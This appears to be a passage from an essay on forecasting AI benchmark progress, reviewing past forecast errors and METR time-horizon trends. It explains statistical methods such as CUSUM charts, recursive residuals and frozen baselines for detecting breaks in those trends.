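Google's Minerva set the 2022 record on the MATH benchmark just before the deadline and nearly reached the level forecasters had expected for 2025. Steinhardt reported that two of the four results for 2022 fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals were accurate and the errors independent, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. Progress was slower than forecast, however, on a benchmark of robustness to deliberately misleading images.

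The forecasters' next predictions are better evidence of how well they use new results. Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023 after seeing the first results. Both he and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were well calibrated on the new scores, which included 69.6% on MATH. The Hypermind forecasters did worst and again predicted too low a score on MMLU, so not everyone corrected enough after the first large surprise.

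The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects. When the institute scored the forecasts in 2025, the results were these:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
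| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four outcomes, the superforecasters by more. The outcomes aren't independent, since better general-purpose models raise all of them. But the participants made these forecasts after Minerva had clearly beaten the earlier MATH forecast, which suggests that many still hadn't adjusted enough.

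Later forecasts erred in both directions. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue for the end of 2025. Several of the median benchmark forecasts were close to the results, and the one for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was somewhat too high. The revenue forecast was far too low. Raising every forecast on the assumption that forecasters underestimate AI would have made some of the benchmark forecasts less accurate.

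### Surprises that later looked normal

People also reinterpret a surprise afterward by choosing another baseline. Kwa and colleagues found o3 well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). One commenter first took this as a sign that the trend had failed, then partly withdrew the claim after redoing the calculation. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, the trend had a doubling time of about 130 days, and o3 was roughly on it.

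The commenter argued that the industry had changed so much after ChatGPT that models from 2019 and 2020 didn't belong to the same pattern and should be dropped. But these models are at the early end of the line, where leverage is high, so removing them greatly changes the slope. The commenter had criticised their inclusion before seeing o3's score, but calculated the 130-day line only afterwards.

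A baseline chosen afterwards can still be right, and forecasters can test it against later models. In August 2025, Redwood Research suggested that o3 was instead a one-time bump and that progress had since been closer to the historical rate. The table extends both trend lines from o3's time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes to later models.

| Model | Bump, then doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 130 days | METR's estimate |
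|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 3.1 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.2 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.0 hours | 7.4 hours | 12.0 hours |

Until mid-November the bump looked like the better explanation. Then Opus 4.5, released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fell almost exactly on the faster line. Opus 4.6 exceeded both, though that comparison is rougher because METR measured it on the enlarged task suite. The 130-day rate also matches METR's later estimates for models since 2023. The commenter's baseline was good, even though it couldn't show that o3 had been predictable.

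The explanation of the 2025 mathematical olympiad did less well. OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal performances that July. Another commenter argued that this was right on trend if time horizons doubled every 3.45 months. The calculation went as follows:

1. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and the gold cutoff was 35 points out of 42, or five of the six problems.
2. A model with an 80% time horizon above 90 minutes should therefore win gold at least half the time.
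3. OpenAI staff expected to release a model with this ability around the end of the year.
4. With a doubling time of 3.45 months, the projected 80% horizon for December 2025 was 98 minutes.

The commenter's rate is almost identical to the 104 days that METR had published in March for 2024 models. But METR had also published 191 and 212 days, and had warned against relying on the shortest window. The commenter chose among these rates after the medals.

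The other steps also left plenty of room for choice. The unreleased models won gold in July, and the same line gives an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes for that month. Dating the result to December nearly tripled the projection. The 80% threshold was also a choice, since a model that solves each problem independently with 74% probability already has an even chance of solving at least five. Olympiad problems aren't software tasks, so there was no strong reason to expect the same horizon on both.

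The argument implied a prediction for released models that METR's results didn't support. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, short of the 98 minutes projected for December. The tournament's superforecasters had given olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, so it was a very large surprise relative to a forecast made beforehand, even if a trend line fitted afterwards accounts for it.

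When METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a commenter argued that chance had probably inflated the result. Based on the model's other benchmark scores, the commenter thought a horizon between 3 hours 10 minutes and 3 hours 30 minutes was more realistic. About six weeks later, METR's enlarged task suite gave an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, even further from the commenter's range. This wasn't an independent test, because many of the tasks were the same.

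*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) forecast a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, based on the relation between 19 models' general capability scores and their time horizons. It was published on 7 April, before METR had released a result, so the forecast could not have been fitted to that result. METR later estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but this estimate was too imprecise to test the forecast well, because its wide interval also included 40 hours.

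### Can such short records support any conclusion?

These records are arguably too short to estimate ρ or β. METR's long-run doubling time has changed three times in about thirteen months. Even if each change were equally likely to go up or down, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. To detect a ρ of 0.5 with 80% probability, a forecaster would need about 30 pairs of successive revisions. At METR's pace, that would take more than ten years.

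The 196-day and 188-day estimates also aren't independent evidence about progress, because most of the models used for the second were already used for the first. Estimating from non-overlapping time windows would avoid this. One forecasting survey defines the doubling time using only record-setting models from the preceding twelve months, so estimates made more than a year apart share no models. But each window would contain few models, so the estimates would be noisy.

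Selection is probably the most serious problem. People discussed o3, the olympiad medals and Opus 4.5 because those results were striking, and few wrote at length about models that matched the trend. Coverage of models is also uneven. In May 2026, METR had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. The cases therefore can't show how often people explain surprises away.

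This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Steinhardt and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The forecasts are fairly strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics and general-knowledge tests from 2021 to 2025. They don't establish that this bias persists, and the AI Digest survey is some evidence that it had weakened by 2025.

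The individual cases can support narrower claims that don't need a large sample. The dates show that the 130-day line came after o3 and that the commenter applied the 3.45-month rate to the olympiad after the medals. They also show that anyone who expected the recent rate to continue could predict in January 2026 that METR's long-run doubling time would be too slow. These claims don't require an estimate of ρ, but they do depend on someone having kept the earlier forecasts with their dates.

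## Ways to keep a surprise on record

Anyone can compare Cotra's January 2026 forecast with later results, because Cotra published the number with its date. If a forecaster refits a trend line and saves only the newest version, there is no earlier forecast to compare. Engineers and economists have worked on this problem for decades. Their methods range from recording forecasts to running a second trend model on only old data.

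### A dated log and a frozen line

The easiest practice is to keep a log. Before each release, the forecaster records the date, the predicted score, the interval, the coefficients of the fitted line and the vintage of the data. The forecaster later adds the first published score and the error. A log works for forecasts based on judgement as well as for fitted lines, and it doesn't need a minimum number of models. It should include unsurprising results, or the surprising ones will dominate it.

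A forecaster can't tell from a log alone which errors matter. Even if the trend never changes, each new model has a 5% chance of scoring above a 90% interval. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the next ten models will. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for combining errors.

A frozen baseline makes a lasting jump easier to see. In the earlier example, where a 5.8-point jump follows eight steady models, every later model stays 5.8 points above the frozen line. If the line is refitted, the errors soon shrink. The first surprise is still in the log, but someone who checks only the latest entries would think the trend line works well.

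### Recursive residuals

Errors from different dates aren't directly comparable, because a line through eight models gives a less certain forecast than a line through twenty. Recursive residuals correct for this. At each release, the forecaster fits the line to the earlier models only, then scales the surprise:

w = surprise / √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Here t is the new model's release date, n is the number of earlier models, t̄ is their mean release date, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of their dates from that mean. If the trend is stable, the values of w are independent, average zero, and have the same variance as the models' normal scatter around the line. Brown, Durbin and Evans based a test on these residuals in 1975. Anthropic's walk-forward check and Epoch AI's expanding-window comparison also compare each model with a trend fitted to earlier data.

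Dufour (1982), in *Recursive Stability Analysis of Linear Regression Relationships*, recommends examining the individual residuals, especially to find the date of a sudden break. They show the same patterns as the unscaled errors. With a scatter of 1 point, the five residuals from the ninth model onwards average 4.6, 2.6, 1.3, 0.4 and −0.3 after the lasting jump. If progress instead speeds up by 1 point per model, they average 0.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8. In a stable trend, five positive residuals in a row occur about 3% of the time.

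Dufour also suggests forecasting several steps ahead. A forecast for the tenth model based on the first eight is off by the full 5.8 points, and adding the ninth reduces the error to 3.2. For the eleventh model, the error is 2.8 points when forecasting two steps ahead and 1.5 when forecasting one. Longer-range forecasts therefore keep a jump visible for longer. But their errors overlap, so two neighbouring misses are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

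Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed a test that adds up the recursive residuals and checks whether the running total crosses a boundary. In *strucchange*, Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues describe the version most people use, which has straight boundaries. This version isn't very sensitive in a short series. With thirteen models and the 5.8-point jump at the ninth, the total typically gets only about 60% of the way to the 5% significance boundary, because the jump also inflates the estimated scatter. A related test adds up squared residuals and is better suited to detecting changes in the scatter. Nielsen and Sohkanen (2009) extended it to series with time trends.

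### CUSUM charts

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up forecast errors but starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

Here z is the forecast error divided by its standard error, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. When the sum passes a chosen threshold, the chart gives an alarm. A second sum uses −z to detect results that are too low. People usually set k to half the shift they want to detect (Bourazas, 2024, *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*).

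The table shows the upward sum through the eight-model example, assuming a known scatter of 1 point, a k of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The slope change adds 1 point per model to the rate of progress. The sums use the average error for each model, so real sums would vary around them.

| Model | Lasting jump, frozen | Lasting jump, refitted | Outlier, frozen | Outlier, refitted | Slope change, frozen | Slope change, refitted |
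|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10th | 7.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 11th | 11.3 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 12th | 14.5 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 13th | 17.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 14th | 20.2 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0 | 10.1 | 6.0 |

Both baselines detect the jump at the tenth model, and neither flags the outlier. The frozen baseline detects faster growth at the thirteenth model, one model sooner than the other baseline.

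The choice between a frozen and a refitted baseline matters much more for a smaller jump. If the ninth and later models are only 3 points too high, the frozen baseline raises an alarm at the eleventh model. With the refitted baseline, the sum peaks at 2.9 and then falls, so the forecaster would usually get no alarm.

A refitted line eventually overshoots after a jump, so it can also cause a false alarm in the other direction. After the 5.8-point jump, the downward sum passes the threshold of 5 at the nineteenth model. After the outlier, it peaks at 4.3, close enough for ordinary noise to push it over.

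Bourazas tested CUSUM charts that keep updating their baseline, using simulated data with no trend. The charts gave a false alarm every 370 observations on average. When a shift of half a standard deviation came after only ten observations, the standard chart barely detected it. Even at its most sensitive setting, the average delay was 289 observations. When the shift came after 100 stable observations, the delay fell to 46. A refitted trend line would probably do worse in short series, because its slope can absorb part of the shift too.

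### Delay and false alarms

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. According to SAS, a statistical software company, the usual way to choose a threshold is to compare the average time to an alarm with and without a real shift. This table gives approximate values for the upward sum with k at 0.5, assuming the forecaster knows the true line and scatter. It converts models to years at one record every 53 days, the recent average for reasoning models on the ECI.

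| Threshold | Models between false alarms | Years between false alarms | Models to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Models to detect a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 340 | 49 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 940 | 136 | 10 | 4 |

A factory that checks its output every few minutes needs a high threshold. AI forecasters get perhaps seven records a year, so a threshold of 5 is higher than they need. A threshold of 3 seems more sensible, although the 5.8-point outlier would then trigger an alarm immediately. In that case, the forecaster can wait for the next model before drawing a conclusion.

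But AI forecasters don't know the true line or scatter, and errors in estimating them can make false alarms far more common. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) simulated CUSUMs that should have gone about 370 samples between false alarms. When the baseline was estimated from only five samples of five measurements each, the average fell to 205. In the worst tenth of the charts, false alarms came every five samples or more often. Epoch AI's September line for reasoning models rests on thirteen scores, so the intervals in the table are probably far too optimistic for it.

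### Testing after every release

Rerunning an ordinary break test after each new model causes a similar problem. A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the forecaster runs it once, but the chance rises with each repeat. If someone tests whether an average is zero after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Chu, White and Stinchcombe point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996) that if such a test is repeated forever, it is certain to report a break even when none has happened.

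One way to keep a surprise on record is to set a boundary in advance for the whole monitoring period. The forecaster first estimates the trend from a history period. As new results arrive, the forecaster re-estimates it from all the data and measures how far the coefficients have moved from their historical values. The boundary widens over time so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at, say, 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

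In one example, Zeileis and colleagues monitored the relation between US consumer spending and income, using monthly data from 1986 to 1989 as the history period. Their method compared recent estimates with the historical ones and raised an alarm in December 1991. When they halved the window for the recent estimates, the alarm came two months earlier.

Monitoring for structural change requires a historical period without a break. *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) assumes that the forecaster already knows the historical relation to be stable. This is hard to establish for AI, since the best-known series have probably changed at least once since 2023. Detection also tends to take longest when a change comes late in the monitoring period. *TWIN* (Bastian and Kutta, 2025) presents a method that shortens this delay by comparing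 two equal windows of data, but a series with seven records a year would take a long time to fill them.

### Terms for jumps and outliers

A forecaster can also add a term for the surprise to the trend model. In 1975 George Box and George Tiao showed how to do this for an event whose date and type of effect are known, and the jump and outlier terms described earlier are examples. The coefficient of an outlier term equals the surprise exactly, and the trend line is the same as if the surprising AI model had been left out of the data. Either term keeps a refit from spreading the surprise across the slope and the other residuals.

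Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, extended this to events with unknown dates and types. Their procedure fits the model, tries each type of event at each date, and adds the one with the largest effect relative to its standard error, if that ratio exceeds a critical value. It repeats this until no more events qualify. It then estimates all the effects together and drops any that are no longer large enough.

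One of their event types is a temporary change, which starts with a jump and then fades. This could suit an AI model whose developer used an unusually large amount of compute. If the extra compute only brought later progress forward, as Todd suggested it might have for Mythos Preview, the jump should fade over the following releases.

Chen and Liu tested several critical values on series of 100 observations. In one set of simulations with a lasting jump of 4 standard deviations, the results were:

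| Critical value | Correctly identified the jump | False detections per series |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 62% | 0.1 |
| 3.5 | 33% | almost none |

The recommended values for shorter series are between 2.5 and 2.9, but the shortest series simulated to set that guideline had 50 observations, far more than any AI trend of record-setting models. The method also can't identify the type of an event at the last observation, so a forecaster who adds a jump term as soon as a surprising model appears is assuming that the jump will last.

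### Robust lines and moving levels

Robust regression gives less influence to results that don't fit the pattern. A simple version is the Theil–Sen line, whose slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of models. If only the ninth model were an outlier, this line would predict the tenth correctly, while the refitted least-squares line would be 2.6 points too high.

The same robustness becomes a problem after a lasting jump. In the example, the Theil–Sen line doesn't move until five models have reached the new level, so it misses each of the ninth to thirteenth models by the full 5.8 points. By the thirteenth, the least-squares line is within half a point. A robust method can treat the first signs of a real break as bad data, and a forecaster who deletes those results might not notice the break for almost a year.

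A robust regression line that barely moves when the newest models are added is a serious problem for forecasting, but it is useful for detecting surprises because the gap between the line and the new results stays visible. The forecaster should keep the down-weighted results on the chart and treat several misses on the same side of the line as a possible break in the trend.

State-space models instead allow the underlying level to change over time. After each result, a procedure known as the Kalman filter moves the estimated level by a fraction K of the forecast error:

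new level = forecast + K × forecast error

Statisticians call these forecast errors innovations. The value of K depends on how much the true level tends to move between models compared with the scatter of individual scores. If the level moves by about half a point per model and the scatter is 1 point, K settles at about 0.4. With a known slope of 2 points per model, the errors after the 5.8-point jump are 5.8, 3.5, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.8. They shrink without changing sign, so they don't create the false appearance of a slowdown.

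Dufour notes that updating a least-squares line one observation at a time is a special case of Kalman filtering. Recursive residuals are therefore the innovations of a model that assumes the true line never moves. A state-space model lets the forecaster set the rate of absorption, K, openly. However, K is hard to estimate from a dozen scores. One large jump can make the level seem naturally unstable, which raises the estimate of K and makes the next jump look less unusual.

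### Forecasting after a jump

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied a remedy for location shifts called an intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the newest model was 5.8 points above the old line, the forecaster expects the next one to be 5.8 points above it too. The slope stays the same, so the jump doesn't raise the predicted growth rate.

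The table compares the typical error (the root mean square) of five methods that forecast the eleventh model after the tenth is out. It again assumes a scatter of 1 point and a possible break at the ninth model.

| Forecast | No change | Lasting jump of 5.8 | Outlier at the ninth | Growth faster by 1 point per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen line | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Refitted line, all ten models | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
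| Line through the last two models | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Refitted line with a jump term | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Frozen line plus the latest error | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The corrected frozen line does well in every column and beats ordinary refitting in all three cases where something changed, partly because the forecaster has already seen the tenth model. Just after an outlier, the corrected forecast for the tenth model would have been 5.8 points too high, compared with 2.6 for the refitted line. The correction also carries the random error in the latest score into the next forecast, so the corrected line does slightly worse than refitting when nothing has changed.

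The results also show why Pesaran and Timmermann don't simply recommend discarding data from before a break. After the lasting jump, a line through only the two new models is right on average, but its typical error is still larger than that of a line through all ten. When the date and size of a break are uncertain, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest testing different windows on held-out data or combining forecasts from several windows. With so few AI models, combining forecasts is probably safer than picking the single best window.

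### When a frozen baseline expires

The main objection to a frozen baseline is that it will eventually flag every new model as a surprise. If the trend changes, every later model will be far from the old line, and repeated alarms will add no information. Even if the trend never changes, the baseline's slope is only an estimate, and a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error as the line extends.

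For a baseline of eight models with a scatter of 1 point, the standard error of the slope is 0.15 points per model. If the estimated slope is too low by that amount, that error alone would push the upward sum past 4 by the twenty-second model, even if progress stayed steady. Dividing each gap by a growing standard error delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it, because all the gaps share the same slope error.

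A reasonable expiry rule is to retire the baseline once the uncertainty of the line itself exceeds the normal scatter of models around it. For a baseline of m models, this happens when

1/m + (t − t̄)²/S > 1

where t̄ and S describe the dates of the baseline models. If the models are evenly spaced, a baseline of eight is good for only two more models, one of thirteen for six more, and one of eighteen for twelve more. Six records take about ten months at the recent pace. The cut-off is a convention, but it has the advantage of depending only on dates, so nobody can adjust it after seeing a score.

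Replacing baselines can hide a slow acceleration if each new baseline is only slightly steeper than the last. The forecaster should keep the old baselines and publish their slopes together.

### One model to forecast, one to watch

These methods suggest an option that keeps the benefits of refitting. The forecaster uses one trend model for predictions and refits it whenever new results arrive. A second model, frozen at a stated date, serves only to detect changes. The forecaster writes the rules for the second model before seeing the scores it will judge. For an index like the ECI, the rules might be:

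1. Fit the frozen line to all record-setting models up to the chosen date, and save their scores.
2. Fit it again without the last two models. If the two lines give very different gaps, a change may have begun before the baseline ended.
3. After each new record, update a CUSUM with k at 0.5 and a threshold of 3. If a single model causes the alarm, wait for the next one to confirm it.
4. After a confirmed alarm, publish the date and the gap. Wait until five models have come out since the break before calling it a jump or faster growth and starting a new baseline.
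5. If there is no alarm, replace the baseline when it expires.
6. If the publisher rescales the index, fit the baseline again to the same models' new scores.

To apply the rules to Anthropic's results, suppose each model's gap from the company's frozen line has a standard error of 2 points. Mythos Preview, 5.8 points above the line, would have raised the sum to 2.4 in April. Opus 4.7, 1.0 point above, would have left it unchanged. Mythos 5 would have raised it to 4.8 in June, triggering an alarm. The alarm would have meant that the old baseline no longer held, but it would not have distinguished a jump from a faster rate of improvement. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the sum suggests, because the two Mythos scores share some of their errors.

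Claude Fable 5.2 wouldn't have caused an alarm by itself. Its score was 6 points above Epoch's September projection, or about 1.7 standard errors as estimated from the upper half of Epoch's interval. That would have added 1.2 to the sum. If the true gap was only 3 or 4 points because Epoch had changed the scale, the score would have added 0.3 to 0.6.

Huberts and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating the two models. They found that updating a baseline during monitoring worked well when the data were stable. It also worked after shifts if the people running the chart could find the cause of an alarm and remove all results since the shift began. In simulations with frequent, large shifts, CUSUMs updated this way averaged 344 samples between false alarms, close to the intended 370. When people couldn't trace the cause, the average fell to 178. For a related chart that gives recent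 results more weight, it fell from 342 to 23.

AI forecasters are usually in the second situation, since they rarely know why a model did well or when the change began. That favours keeping new results out of the detection baseline. But Huberts and colleagues simulated independent measurements around a constant average, with up to 2,000 samples. AI scores follow a trend, have correlated errors and arrive only a few times a year, so choosing exact settings for AI would require separate simulations.

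Forecasters must also choose a freezing date, and an early or late date can make the same model look more or less surprising. Writing the date down in advance limits this problem, and publishing the gap from both frozen lines in the second rule shows how much the choice matters.

| Practice | What it keeps | What it misses | False alarms | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting alone | The current best-fitting line | Old forecasts and the cause of a steeper slope | No alarms, but the line can suggest a false slowdown after a jump | About three models |
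| Dated log | Every forecast and its error | Whether the errors form a pattern | About 1 in 10 results outside a 90% interval | One forecast |
| Frozen baseline | The full gap for every later model | Changes that began before the freezing date | Increasingly common as the line ages | Eight or more models, preferably thirteen |
| Recursive residuals | Comparable errors from each release | Later signs of a jump, as the line adapts | Known rate for each model, but they add up | Three models to begin, about ten to be useful |
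| CUSUM | Small errors in the same direction | Small jumps, if the baseline keeps refitting | Set by the threshold, but higher with a poorly estimated baseline | A baseline and an estimate of scatter |
| Sequential monitoring | Movement away from the historical trend | Small changes, and late ones for a long time | Total chance fixed in advance | A long, stable history |
| Outlier and jump terms | The size and date of each event | The type of event at the newest model | Depend on the critical value | Several models after the event |
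| Robust regression | A visible gap for unusual results | The start of a real break, if used for forecasting | Few from single outliers | A clear majority of models on the old trend |
| State-space model | A record of forecast errors and the rate of absorption | Jumps that the model treats as normal movement | Depend on the assumed movement and scatter | Dozens of results to estimate K well |
| Two models | An updated forecast and the gap from the old trend | Changes too small or slow for the frozen line to detect | Set by the CUSUM and expiry rules | Enough models for a frozen baseline, and rules set in advance |
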